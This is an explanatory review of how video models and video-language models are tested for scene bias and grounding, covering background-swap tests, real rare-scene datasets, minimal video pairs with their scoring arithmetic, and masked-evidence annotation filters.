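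| Test | Swin-T | Swin-T with FAME | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 73.95 | 73.81 | −0.14 |
| SCUBA | 41.74 | 48.79 | +7.05 |
| SCUFO | 18.17 | 21.27 | +3.10 |
| Contrasted accuracy | 25.93 | 30.03 | +4.10 |

FAME raised SCUBA accuracy by about 7 points, but part of that gain may come from static cues on the person, because the model also got better at naming actions from a single frozen frame. Subtracting contrasted accuracy from SCUBA accuracy gives the share of clips that the model got right both moving and frozen, which rose from 15.81% to 18.76%. About 3 of the 7 points therefore come from clips on which the model doesn't need movement. Li and colleagues ran each Kinetics experiment only once, so the exact split is uncertain.

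Contrasted accuracy can overstate or understate a model's use of movement. A model may fail on a frozen clip because the chosen frame is blurred or hides the instrument, and succeed on the moving clip because another frame shows it clearly. It would then get credit for using movement when it only needed a better view. Conversely, an archer at full draw is recognisable from one frame, and a model that recognises the action in both clips gets no credit, even if it followed her movement in the moving one. A low SCUFO score is only desirable where a still picture of the person isn't enough to identify the action.

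SCUBA includes a check that HAT's swaps would benefit from. Li and colleagues showed each video to three paid workers and asked whether the moving parts showed the labelled action. The majority said yes for 96% of the videos made from UCF101, 86% of those from HMDB51 (a similar dataset with 51 actions) and 85% of those from Kinetics. Pasting therefore leaves most actions recognisable to people. The 85% can't be compared with Swin-T's 41.74% to measure a gap between humans and machines, because the workers only had to confirm the right label, while the model had to pick it from 400.

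### From classifiers to video-language models

The models in these tests are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues tested newer kinds of model on HAT's random swaps, including CLIP and SigLIP2, which match single images to text, and InternVL3, an open video-language model. To make the comparison fair, every model chose from five options: the person's action, the background's action and three random others. The figures are percentages, and the last column is the remainder.

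| Model | Person's action | Background's action | One of the random options |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly (classifier) | 35.8 | 55.4 | 8.8 |
| CLIP | 29.3 | 53.7 | 17.1 |
| SigLIP2 | 25.5 | 58.9 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 40.3 | 48.8 | 10.9 |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 45.7 | 48.4 | 5.9 |

InternVL3 favours the background less than the other models do, and the larger version follows the two cues almost equally often. Its 45.7% is not comparable with the 16.8% from 2022, because choosing from five options is much easier than choosing from 400. SlowOnly named the person's action in 11.7% of clips when it had to choose from all 400 labels. The number of options also affects how often a model favours one cue over the other. Among the answers that named one of the two actions, SlowOnly chose the person's action 31% of the time with 400 labels and 39% with five.

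Making InternVL3 ten times larger helped it name the person's action more often, but nearly all of the gain came from clips on which the smaller version had picked a random option. The two versions chose the action that matched the background about equally often. Giving the model more frames worked better, since it both reduced these errors and raised the number of correct answers. This fits the poor results of CLIP and SigLIP2, which saw only the middle frame.

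Some backgrounds were much more misleading than others. CLIP answered "presenting weather forecast" for 89% of the clips with a background from that class, but backgrounds from "dancing ballet" and "playing clarinet" never led it to give those answers. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how distinctive each scene is. The other four of their five most misleading backgrounds came from decorating a Christmas tree, cutting pineapple, ice skating and cleaning a toilet. In three of these four, the distinctive feature is an object the person was handling. HAT leaves that object in the scene, so an apparent preference for scenery may often be a preference for objects.

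OpenAI's GPT-4o mini behaved much like the smaller InternVL3. With a neutral question, it named the person's action in 39.1% of clips and the background's in 51.4%. All of these models are now old, and nobody seems to have published HAT scores for the leading models of 2026, which may behave differently. *Seeing vs. Believing* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 synthetic scenes of unlikely actions, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger. Ordinary open models performed at chance, while the best proprietary model reached 0.88 accuracy, close to the human score of 0.95. That test concerns expectations from language rather than backgrounds, but it shows that the strongest models don't necessarily share a failure common to open models.

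The most recent evidence on scenes covers open models of about eight billion parameters. In *MoHallBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) left the videos unedited and asked yes-or-no questions about actions that did not occur. They asked each question in a positive and a negative form and averaged the results, so a model that always says yes scores 50%. For each absent action a and scene s, they calculated P(a | s), which measures how common the action is in that scene across the dataset. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 66.2% on the absent actions with the lowest P(a | s) and 48.6% on those with the highest.

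This looks like a direct measure of scene bias, but a second result complicates it. Some actions, such as picking something up, are common in every scene. To separate them from actions that belong to a particular place, Chen and colleagues use pointwise mutual information:

PMI(s, a) = log [P(a | s) / P(a)].

PMI is high when the scene makes the action much more likely than usual, and near zero when the action is equally common everywhere. The model did best on common actions with a high PMI (66.6%) and worst on those with a low PMI (41.7%), the opposite of what we would expect if the scene were causing the errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model requires stronger visual evidence before it reports a distinctive action. Whether or not that is the reason, much of the fall from 66.2% to 48.6% may reflect a tendency to say yes to ordinary actions in any scene.

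### Real people in the wrong place

Footage of real people in unusual settings avoids the cut edges and missing mugs, but it is hard to find, so the datasets are small. The *Mimetics* dataset of Weinzaepfel and Rogez has 713 YouTube clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions, such as playing the violin. The researchers searched in several languages, watched hours of video and kept clips in which a human observer could recognise the action. Their standard network was 74.5% accurate on Kinetics but only 8.6% accurate on *Mimetics*.

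They also noted for each clip whether any object or the scene gave a clue. The network's accuracy was 4.5% on the 584 clips with neither and 8.4% across all 713 clips, which implies about 26% on the 129 clips with at least one clue. The 8.4% differs slightly from the 8.6% figure because it weights clips equally rather than classes. Even a partial clue from the context seems to help a great deal.

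Mimes are still a strange test of scene bias because they remove the object along with the scene, as HAT's swaps do, and also change the movements. A mime artist reading an invisible newspaper swings their head to make the reading obvious, which real readers don't do. The network scored 4.9% on professional mimes and 9.8% on other people. The large number of labels also lowers the scores. When Zhou and colleagues tested SlowOnly on Mimetics, it reached 6.3% choosing from all 400 labels and 57.6% choosing from five. The larger InternVL3 reached 66.6% with five options.

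Chung and colleagues found that models with higher swap human accuracy also tend to do better on Mimetics, and took this as support for their synthetic clips. But the correlation doesn't show that HAT isolates the effect of the place, because both tests remove the object, and better models may do better on any hard test.

ARAS (Action with Rare Scenes) is a closer match to the original question. To build it, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Representation Bias in Action Recognition*, searched YouTube for Kinetics actions in places where they seldom happen and checked the results by hand. They kept about ten videos for each of 104 actions. The people use real objects in real light, and only the place is unusual. TSN's accuracy fell from 76.2% on ordinary clips to 55.8% on the 64 ARAS classes that matched its training. The training clips came only from the most common scenes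 for each action, which may have made the drop larger.

Li and colleagues also tested Swin-T on ARAS, so pasted and real backgrounds can be compared using the same model. It scored 74.0% on Kinetics, 41.7% on SCUBA and 60.2% on ARAS. Accuracy therefore fell by 14 points when people were in an unusual place in real footage, and by 32 points in edited footage. The comparison is rough, because the two sets contain different actions and videos and a rare place may still look somewhat familiar. But it suggests that a good part of the loss on pasted clips is due to the editing or to lost objects. FAME's improvement also shrank, from 7 points on SCUBA to 0.2 points on ARAS, where it raised accuracy from 60.2% to 60.4%.

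*MASH-VLM* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests video-language models on 719 real videos of actions in unusual places, such as boxing in a library, and 601 videos of empty scenes. Each model answered two yes-or-no questions about each action, one whose correct answer was "yes" and one whose correct answer was "no", and got credit only if both answers were right. Random guessing would earn 25%, and always saying yes would earn nothing. VideoChat2, a 2024 model, scored 42.0% on actions in unusual places and 30.8% on the empty scenes. Video-ChatGPT scored 5.8% and 15.3%. Scores so far below guessing suggest that the model agrees with almost everything, so they reveal little about how it uses the scene. The empty scenes are still useful, because if a model reports skiing on an empty mountain, the error can't come from misreading a badly pasted figure.

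### When the scene is good evidence

Many scenes are good evidence about what people do in them. Someone sliding down a snowy slope in the distance is probably skiing, even if the skis are too small to see. Chung and colleagues nevertheless describe a model that does well on background-only clips as "right for the wrong reason". When Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on people cut out of their surroundings, its accuracy on ordinary clips fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. They concluded that the background remains important for understanding actions, although their cut-outs also removed objects as well as places.

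Probability theory makes the objection more precise. Assume that, for a given action, the person's appearance doesn't depend on the place. Then the odds of "playing violin" against "throwing a baseball" are

[P(person | violin) / P(person | baseball)] × [P(violin | place) / P(baseball | place)].

The first factor is the evidence from the person, and the second is what the place suggests. Suppose the arm movement fits violin playing 20 times better than it fits baseball, but baseball is 100 times more common than violin playing on a baseball field. The odds are then 20 to 100, so baseball is five times more likely, and a perfect reasoner would name it. If the violin is clearly visible, the first factor might be 10,000. The odds would then be 100 to 1 for the violin, and the same reasoner would name the violin despite the field.

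In a random HAT swap, the background always suggests the wrong action, so guessing from the background fails even though it works well on ordinary videos. HAT also removes handheld objects, such as a violin, that would have identified the action. A model that names the action the background suggests may therefore be making a reasonable guess from weak evidence. The error is a real fault when the clip contains strong enough evidence of the correct action to outweigh the background. So it matters whether human viewers can recognise the action in the edited clip, and a test should keep the objects in people's hands.

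The objection also depends on what the answer is for. A model that takes snow as a sign of skiing is useful for sorting holiday videos, but not for checking whether anyone actually skied, because the scene looks the same either way. In a test of whether a correct answer rests on the evidence, relying on the background is a shortcut even when the background reliably predicts the action.

*UCF101-AD* tests whether a model can reject an action that the setting suggests but the video doesn't show. In *Learning to Deny*, Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026) collected real clips, with no pasted figures, that have the usual scene and objects of a UCF101 action but not the action itself. For example, a person sits near a piano without playing, or players dribble and pass on a basketball court but nobody dunks. The model chooses from 11 descriptions, including the missing action and "None".

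Most of the video-language models scored above 90% on clips that showed the action, but only 20% to 35% when it was absent. The best result on the absent actions was 51.5%, from VideoLLaMA3-7B. Increasing model size helped more than it did with HAT. Qwen2.5-VL rose from 19.8% with three billion parameters to 45.7% with 72 billion. Human participants judged 86.6% of the absent actions to be absent, though they only had to judge one action at a time.

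A model might score badly here because it is biased against the answer "None". Abdullah and colleagues checked this by replacing the missing action in the list with a random one. Accuracy rose, often almost to the level on clips that showed the action, so the models do choose "None" when no option fits the scene. This doesn't show that they detected the missing movement, because without the action that matches the scene, a model can rule out the other options from the scene alone.

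## Pairs of videos that share a scene but need different answers

A violinist on a concert stage may be playing or only posing for a photograph. To find out whether a model can tell the difference, a tester can film the same person on the same stage twice, once drawing the bow across the strings and once holding it still, and ask about each clip, "Is the person playing or posing?" The stage, violin and clothes are the same in both clips, so the model can't use them to tell which answer belongs to which clip. Two nearly identical videos with the same question but different correct answers form a minimal pair. The model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both.

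### What pair scoring adds

Item accuracy is the share of individual answers that are correct, and pair accuracy is the share of pairs with two correct answers. Suppose each question has two options. A model that doesn't detect the difference between the clips and gives both the same answer is right on exactly one of them, so it gets 50% item accuracy and 0% pair accuracy. A model that guesses at random, separately for each clip, also gets 50% item accuracy on average, but it gets both clips right in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs.

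Let a be item accuracy, p pair accuracy and e the share of pairs with exactly one correct answer. A pair with two correct answers contributes two and a pair with one contributes one, so the average number of correct answers per pair is

2a = 2p + e, which gives e = 2(a − p).

With a = 0.70 and p = 0.45, exactly one answer is right in 2 × (0.70 − 0.45) = 50% of pairs, and both are wrong in the remaining 5%.

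When there are only two options, these shares also show how often the model gave both clips in a pair the same answer, which is what happens when it gets exactly one right. If it gets both wrong, it has given each clip the other's correct answer.

| Model | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy | Same answer to both clips | Answers the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats its answer | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
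| Guesses separately | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Worked example | 70% | 45% | 50% | 5% |

The model in the worked example answered both clips correctly in 45% of pairs, but some of those successes may be luck. If it sees the difference in a share s of pairs and has even odds on each clip in the rest, its accuracy on single clips is a = s + (1 − s)/2. With a = 70%, s = 2a − 1 = 40%. The other 5 points of pair accuracy would be lucky guesses, equal to the 5% of pairs in which it swapped the two answers.

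With four options, guessing separately on each video gives a pair accuracy of 1/16, or about 6%. The formula for e still holds, but getting exactly one video in a pair right no longer means that the model gave the same answer to both.

### Where the pairs come from

The simplest source of such pairs is existing footage. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) collects 55,000 multiple-choice items about physical events from nine video sources, including first-person video, robot recordings and clips from tests of intuitive physics. Every item has a partner with a similar video and the same question but an opposing answer. This approach has produced by far the largest of the sets discussed here, and real footage has no editing flaws. But existing videos seldom show the same scene twice with only one thing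 changed, so how closely the videos in a pair match depends on the available footage.

The search rule also determines what counts as a pair. *VidHalluc* (2024), an earlier benchmark of mined footage, paired videos that scored high for similarity of meaning under CLIP or SigLIP but low for similarity of appearance under DINOv2, a network trained only on images. Clips of someone playing the violin in a garden and someone tuning one on a stage might pass such a rule, but they would not be a minimal pair, because a model could tell them apart by the background.

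For *TimeBlind*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote the questions before obtaining the videos. GPT-5 drafted pairs of descriptions, such as a girl walking in a park who gradually speeds up or gradually slows down, along with two opposite questions. The researchers then had people act out and film 58% of the pairs, cut 24% from different moments of the same internet video and simulated 18%. They kept a pair only if two annotators independently confirmed that the static content matched, that only the intended aspect of timing or movement differed, and that the questions were clear and correct. The dataset has 600 pairs, each with two videos and two questions, for a total of 2,400 combinations of video and question.

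*Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes DyBench, a set of 1,507 video pairs made by editing clips in three ways. Playing a clip backwards turns opening into closing. Mirroring it turns a movement to the left into one to the right. Joining two segments in the opposite order changes which event comes first. The clips come from older research datasets and the web, and the researchers checked every pair by hand for matching content, unintended cues and clear answers. A reversed clip contains the same frames as the original, so the scene stays more constant than if it were filmed twice.

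VidPair-Halluc is entirely synthetic. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, generated its 1,000 pairs as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a story in three sentences with a gap for an action or a property. For example, a woman may "choose" or "fold" a dress.
2. An image model draws the scene, and an image editor changes the foreground for the other version.
3. A video model turns each sentence into a five-second clip. Each new clip starts from the last frame of the one before, so that the scene carries over.
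4. The three clips together form a 15-second video. Some pairs instead differ because the researchers reversed the whole sequence, or replaced or masked one clip.
5. Human reviewers discard pairs with drifting backgrounds, unclear foreground events or visible artefacts.

Video generators can show almost any event in almost any scene, and they are improving. When the team moved to a newer version of its generator, the share of generated material that passed human review at the first attempt rose from about 63% to 83%.

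DualityVidQA-Test, by contrast, has 600 pairs, each made up of a real clip and a copy edited so that something impossible or odd happens, such as an object vanishing (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *Taming Hallucinations*). A video editor removes or replaces objects by redrawing the area around them. To break a law of physics, an image editor changes one frame, and a video model generates the transition from the original frame to the changed one. The researchers sampled about 2,000 pairs, had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft questions, and asked three annotators and three expert reviewers to filter and correct them. Each question has four options.

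### How people and models score

The five sets use different scoring rules, so the percentages below can only be compared within a row. The VidPair-Halluc figures cover the yes-or-no questions.

| Benchmark | What earns credit | Separate guessing | People | Best general-purpose model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Video Pairs | both videos right | 25 | 92.9 | 40.2 (best open model in 2025) |
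| TimeBlind | both videos right on both questions | 6.3 | 98.2 | 48.2 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| DyBench | both videos right | 13.3 | – | 71.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| VidPair-Halluc | average of two strict scores | about 25 | 74.3 | 49.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| DualityVidQA-Test | both videos right | 6.3 | – | 74.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

All of these models predate the leading ones of late 2026, so the gaps between models and people may have narrowed.

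*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes the 40.2% score on Minimal Video Pairs as close to the guessing rate of 25%. How close it is depends on how the model answers when it misses the difference between the two clips. If it guesses separately for each clip, it detected the difference in about (40.2 − 25) / 75 = 20% of pairs. If it gives both clips the same answer, it can't get a pair right by chance, so it detected the difference in 40.2% of pairs.

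TimeBlind's main score, instance accuracy, is stricter than pair accuracy because it requires four correct answers. Li and colleagues also report pair accuracy, which they call question accuracy. People scored 98.8% on it and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.2%. Gemini's item accuracy was 76.2%, so it gave both clips the same answer in 2 × (76.2 − 60.2) = 32% of cases and swapped the two answers in about 8%. Keye-VL-1.5, an open model with eight billion parameters, gave both clips the same answer in 76% of cases, so its pair accuracy was only 17.5%, even though its item accuracy of 55.6% looks slightly better than guessing.

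The 6.3% guessing rate for instance accuracy is the chance of getting four independent guesses right. A model that treats "speeding up" and "slowing down" as opposites, but guesses which one each video shows, would answer both questions about each video consistently and score 25%. Of the 12 open models with up to ten billion parameters, only Molmo2 scored higher, at 31.2%. The others may have interpreted the questions correctly but detected little of the difference between the videos.

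GPT-5's instance accuracy also varied with the type of difference between the paired videos. It was 58.3% when they differed in what happened, such as shaking a cup or holding it still, but 32.4% when they differed in how something happened, such as its speed or force.

Du and colleagues later ran newer models on TimeBlind. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45.5% and GPT-5.1 scored 27.0%, both below the 46.3% that GPT-5 scored in the original tests. They gave the models 32 frames per clip, while the original tests used one frame per second. The comparison shows how much a score can depend on the setup, not that the models got worse.

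On Du and colleagues' DyBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 92.3% of pairs right when the videos differed in forward or backward playback and 84.3% when they differed in the order of two events, but only 36.8% when they differed in the direction of movement. GPT-5.1 scored 44.9% overall, below the small Qwen3-VL-8B at 50.4%. Du and colleagues give no human score, so some of the errors may be due to unclear clips.

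The human score on VidPair-Halluc shows why such a baseline is needed. The benchmark's main score for yes-or-no questions combines two shares, weighted by the number of questions and videos: questions answered correctly for both videos of a pair, and videos with every question answered correctly. People scored 74.3%. With two questions per video, that would mean about 86% of single answers were right if their errors were independent (0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74). On TimeBlind, people got 99.3% of single answers right. Some of VidPair-Halluc's generated clips or questions are probably unclear, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 49.2% is better compared with 74.3% than with 100%. GPT-5 mini, a newer but smaller model, scored 29.3%.

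On DualityVidQA-Test, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 92.5% of questions correctly on the real clips and 80.3% on the edited ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 95.8% and 62.8%, and got both clips in a pair right 58.9% of the time. The pair score therefore depends mostly on the edited clips. High accuracy on the real clips is not strong evidence that a model used the video, because the correct answer is usually also the most plausible option. VideoChat2-HD, an older model, scored 25.4% on the real clips and 27.2% on the edited ones, about what guessing would give. But it got only 0.7% of pairs right, well below the 6.3% expected from guessing separately on each clip, so it must usually have given both clips the same answer.

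### Evidence that never arrives and evidence that loses out

When a model gives both clips the same answer, its language model may never have received the difference between them, or it may have received it but relied on something else, such as an expectation about how events usually go. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*. They ran their benchmark, REVEAL, which has five tests, on 11 models. Most of the tests don't use minimal pairs, but like minimal pairs, they include a shortcut that conflicts with the visual evidence. The figures are percentages.

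| Test | What the model has to do | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera motion | name a pan, tilt or zoom over a still scene | 98 | 10–20 (range for all models) |
| Cross-frame integration | keep its correct answers when each frame shows only a quarter of the scene | over 92 | 11 |
| False claims | reject a confident but false statement about the video | 89.6 | 78.9 |
| Reordered recipes | report the steps in the order shown, not the usual order | 94.9 | 69.1 |
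| Temporal anomalies | notice shuffled frames or missing stretches | 97.0 | 30.6 |

In the cross-frame test, black strips hide three quarters of every frame, and four successive frames together show the whole picture. Gemini's accuracy fell from 74% on the normal videos to 8% on these. The models were allowed to abstain, which probably explains part of the drop.

To find out where the evidence gets lost, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read one fact from the numbers at one stage inside a model. These probes had to tell whether a video was playing forwards or backwards, the difference between the videos in many DyBench pairs. In the Qwen model they examined, probe accuracy was 73.1% on the output of the video encoder and 67.9% in an early layer of the language model. In two late layers it was only 51.4% and 53.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Sethuraman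 and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the direction of time and then overrides it with its expectations.

Camera motion gave a different pattern. The probe had to distinguish four kinds of motion, so guessing would score 25%. It scored 39.3% at the encoder and 32–37% in the language model. The signal was clearly weak before it reached the language model, but the researchers' description of it as never encoded is too strong, because 39.3% is 14 points above guessing and a more powerful classifier might detect more.

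A probe shows what information a simple classifier can extract at a given stage, not whether the model uses it. The direction of time might become unreadable in late layers because the model overrides it, or because the model stores it in another form. A second experiment gives more direct evidence, because the researchers changed the video and measured the effect on the output. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the last action in a cooking video, using a question that listed the steps of the recipe. They then replaced the video with random noise and compared the model's next-word probabilities using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.10 with this leading question and 1.98 with a neutral one, so the model could respond to the video but barely did when the wording suggested an answer.

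If the encoder loses the evidence, rewording the question won't bring it back, but a model that overrides the evidence might be trained or prompted to rely on it more. The probes cover only Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models, so the same failure may have a different cause in other models.

Another way to isolate the encoder is to leave out the language model. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) applies probes to video encoders on Minimal Video Pairs and keeps the rule that a pair counts as correct only if both clips are judged correctly. However, the task is now to judge whether an event is physically plausible rather than to answer the original question, so a failure on one task doesn't show what caused a failure on the other.

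### What else could separate the two clips

A model that answers both clips in a pair correctly has either responded to some difference between them or got lucky. That difference may not be the intended event. It could be an artefact of editing, for example. In DualityVidQA-Test, the real clip normally goes with the ordinary answer and the edited clip with the strange one. A model could therefore get both right without recognising the event, by picking the strangest option only when it detects a slight flicker where the editor redrew the picture.

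This strategy requires the model to distinguish ordinary options from strange ones, and a training experiment suggests that it can. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's pair accuracy fell from 52.8% to 29.0% after training on real clips alone, and to 13.1% after training on edited clips alone. The model may have learned to prefer one type of option whatever the video showed, but this is a guess because Huang and colleagues don't break the results down by type of clip. If the guess is correct, a model would need only a sign of editing to choose the right type of option.

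Human reviewers can remove visible artefacts, as they did for VidPair-Halluc, but a model may pick up traces that people don't see. A better safeguard is to treat both clips the same way. Both videos in a VidPair-Halluc pair are synthetic, and DyBench's pairs about the order of events have a join in both versions. Testers could also edit some clips in the opposite direction, turning a strange event into an ordinary one, so that signs of editing no longer predict the answer. To check a finished set, they could mask the event in each clip and train a classifier to tell real clips from edited ones. If it succeeds, the clips differ in something other than the event.

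Du and colleagues ran a simpler check on DyBench by withholding parts of the video. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in percent.

| Input | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full video | 82.2 | 71.7 |
| One random frame | 43.3 | 6.8 |
| Frames in random order | 41.6 | 7.7 |
| Question and options only | 42.8 | 6.1 |
| Separate guessing | 35.1 | 13.3 |

The wording alone raised item accuracy above guessing, but it couldn't help a model get both clips in a pair right. Text-only pair accuracy would be zero if the two prompts were identical, but it is slightly higher because the order of the options sometimes differs between the two clips. The single-frame result makes it unlikely that Gemini relied on artefacts visible in a still image, though a model trained on similar pairs might learn to use them.

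This check could miss signs of alteration that depend on the order of frames, such as smoke sinking back into a chimney when a clip runs backwards. But both models did worse on the altered clips. Gemini was right on 88.3% of the originals, which implies 76.1% on the altered versions, since there are equally many of each. For GPT-5.1, the figures are 76.7% and 50.7%. If signs of alteration had given the answers away, we would expect higher accuracy on the altered clips. The models may instead have answered as if events ran in their usual direction.

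A second weakness is that someone has to decide when two clips are similar enough. For VidPair-Halluc, Huang and colleagues measured similarity with DINOv2, and pairs with the same background scored 0.94 on average, compared with 0.21 for random pairs. However, they compared only the first frame of each five-second clip, so a background that changes later would not lower the score. A small change, such as a lamp going out behind the violinist, may also have little effect on a score for the whole frame. Testers can compare every frame with the intended change masked, and ask people to look for other differences. The two annotators for TimeBlind agreed in 94.3% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.835 (kappa corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1).

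The same problem affects a comparison between benchmarks. Huang and colleagues found that most models scored much lower on VidPair-Halluc than on VidHalluc, and they take this as a sign that controlling the background makes the task much harder. But VidHalluc uses real footage and VidPair-Halluc uses generated video, so part of the drop may come from the generated clips.

Even an exact transformation can change more than the tester intended. If a car drives to the right, mirroring the clip makes it drive to the left, but also makes it face left, so a model could name the direction of travel from one still frame. If the original is played backwards instead, the car moves left while still facing right, and a model that relies on where the car is facing would get the direction wrong. Across DyBench as a whole, single frames were of little use for getting pairs right, but Du and colleagues don't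 report that test separately for the direction of movement.

The violinist's head and shoulders also move when she plays, so a model that answers "playing" whenever anything moves would pass the pair from the start of this section. Adding a second question, such as "Is the person posing?", wouldn't expose this model, because the same cue answers both questions. The tester needs a third clip in which the bow stays still while something else moves, perhaps a person turning the pages. The correct answer is "posing", and a model that responds to any movement would get it wrong. To find out which movement a model relies on in the original clip, the tester has to hide one and leave the other visible. Someone must first mark where the evidence is in the video.

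## How the regions that decide an answer are annotated and checked

To hide only the violinist's bow, a tester needs its position in every frame and some assurance that nothing else in the clip reveals the answer. An annotation gives the position, but testers must check separately whether the marked region includes all the evidence. Zhang and colleagues did this for *CaST-Bench*, their May 2026 set of questions about causes and effects. They blacked out the marked evidence and dropped every question that a model could still answer.

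### From tracked objects to finished questions

In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a woman stops because a child bends down. The question, "Why did the woman stop?", doesn't mention the child, so a model has to find the child to answer. The evidence has two parts, the child bending down (the cause) and the woman waiting (the effect). They call such a list of evidence a causal chain.

They built the set in seven steps, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the video-language model:

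1. They started from a public collection of everyday videos in which experts had already outlined and tracked the objects. Gemini kept the clips that show several people doing different things.
2. For each tracked object, Gemini watched a cropped video that follows the object and wrote a time-stamped log of what it does. Seven professional annotators corrected these logs against the original video.
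3. Gemini read the corrected descriptions, watched the video and wrote six questions, each with an answer and one to five pieces of evidence. A piece of evidence consists of an object, a start time, an end time and a reason. A program then copied the object's boxes for those seconds from the existing tracks.
4. Language models helped to write five wrong options for each question.
5. A text-only filter removed questions that a language model could answer without the video.
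6. A masking filter removed questions that a video-language model could answer with the evidence blacked out.
7. Human annotators reviewed the question, the answer and the causal chain.

The boxes should fit their objects well because they come from expert tracks, but Gemini selected which objects and which seconds count as evidence. Gemini was instructed to list only evidence whose removal would make the question unanswerable, but the instruction doesn't guarantee that it did. It could also choose only from tracked objects, so an untracked traffic light couldn't appear in a causal chain even if it was the reason a driver stopped.

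Two of the wrong options target different shortcuts. A language model wrote one from the question alone, so it sounds plausible to anyone who hasn't seen the video. The other involves an object in the video that is unrelated to the cause. The remaining three are near copies of the correct answer and of these two options, each with one detail changed. In one video, a child on a balance bike stops because an adult is adjusting the child's shoe. In a near copy of this answer, the adult is adjusting the helmet.

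The final set has 2,066 questions on 1,015 videos, about 40% of the candidates, with an average of 2.36 pieces of evidence per question. Gemini still answered 23.1% of the questions correctly without the video, above the 16.7% expected by chance, so some wording cues got past the text-only filter or came back when annotators revised the questions.

### What the masking filter proves

For the masking filter, Zhang and colleagues blacked out the boxes around every piece of evidence and around the person the question is about. They gave the filter model the masked video, the question, the six answer options and an extra option, "Unable to determine".

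They give three reasons why a model might still answer correctly: the causal chain may be incomplete, something outside the boxes may reveal the answer, or the wording or a bias in the dataset may be enough to answer from. The model might also guess correctly, though the extra option should make this rarer. The filter can't distinguish these cases, so it also drops questions whose annotations could have been repaired.

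The filter also tends to remove questions that have a visual shortcut. In the clip of the violinist on the concert stage, the stage still suggests music after a black box covers the violinist. A filter model might well choose "playing the violin", and the question would be removed. Questions like this are the ones on which a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the right evidence.

A wrong answer or an "Unable to determine" is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how the same model would have answered from the full video.

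| Full video | Masked video | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Not correct | The mask hid something this model needed |
| Correct | Correct | The annotation is incomplete, another cue gives the answer away, or the model guessed |
| Not correct | Not correct | The question was too hard for this model, so the result says little about the mask |
| Not correct | Correct | Probably a lucky guess |

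The filter uses only the masked video, so it keeps questions from both the first and third rows. The third row is probably large, since Gemini 2.5 Pro answers only about half of the finished questions correctly even with the full video. Requiring a correct answer on the full video first would exclude the third row, but it would also limit the set to questions the filter model can already answer.

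Even in the first row, the result holds only for the filter model. For example, a mirror at the back of the stage might reflect the moving bow. If the filter model overlooks the small reflection, the question is kept, and a model with sharper vision can later answer it from outside the marked region. A black box that follows a person can also be a cue, because its movement shows when the person stops walking.

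Masking the subject of the question weakens the test further. Suppose the annotation for the question about the woman mistakenly listed a passing dog instead of the child. The mask would hide the dog and the woman, and the filter model might fail only because it couldn't find the woman. The question would then stay in the set with the wrong evidence unless the human review caught the mistake.

The filter also can't detect evidence that doesn't belong in the chain. A larger mask makes a question more likely to pass, and if the mask covered the whole frame, every question that needs the video would pass. A tester could instead mask one piece of evidence at a time. If the model still answers correctly, that piece may be unnecessary, or another piece may give the same information.

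Comparing the marked region with other parts of the picture helps show whether it matters more to the answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering*, tested this on 200 questions from their benchmark, ST-Evidence, by pixelating either the marked objects or randomly chosen regions without evidence. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Version of the video | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
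|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| Evidence pixelated | 61.1 | 58.3 |
| Other regions pixelated | 76.4 | 73.7 |

Pixelating the evidence lowered both models' accuracy by about 15 points more than pixelating other regions did. If those regions were about as large as the evidence, the annotators marked, on average, content the models need. But both models kept about three quarters of their original accuracy with the evidence pixelated. Some of their remaining correct answers are guesses, and some may come from the position and movement of the pixelated shapes. The rest must come from the wording of the questions or from parts of the video that nobody marked. Many of these questions would have failed the *CaST-Bench* filter.

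### Spans, outlines, cues and programs

The simplest annotation is a time span. In *Can I Trust Your Answer?*, Xiao, Yao and colleagues (2024) added spans by hand to about 10,500 questions from an existing dataset, NExT-QA, to create NExT-GQA. One question is why there is torn wrapping paper on the ground at the end of the video. The answer is that a boy threw it there, so the evidence comes earlier than the moment mentioned in the question.

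Only the validation and test questions have marked spans because marking them takes a lot of work, according to *Grounded-VideoLLM* (2024). *DiffGround* (2026) reports that spans in the test set average 6.7 seconds, in videos of about 40 seconds. A span marks when the violinist plays, but it covers the whole frame, including the stage as well as the violin.

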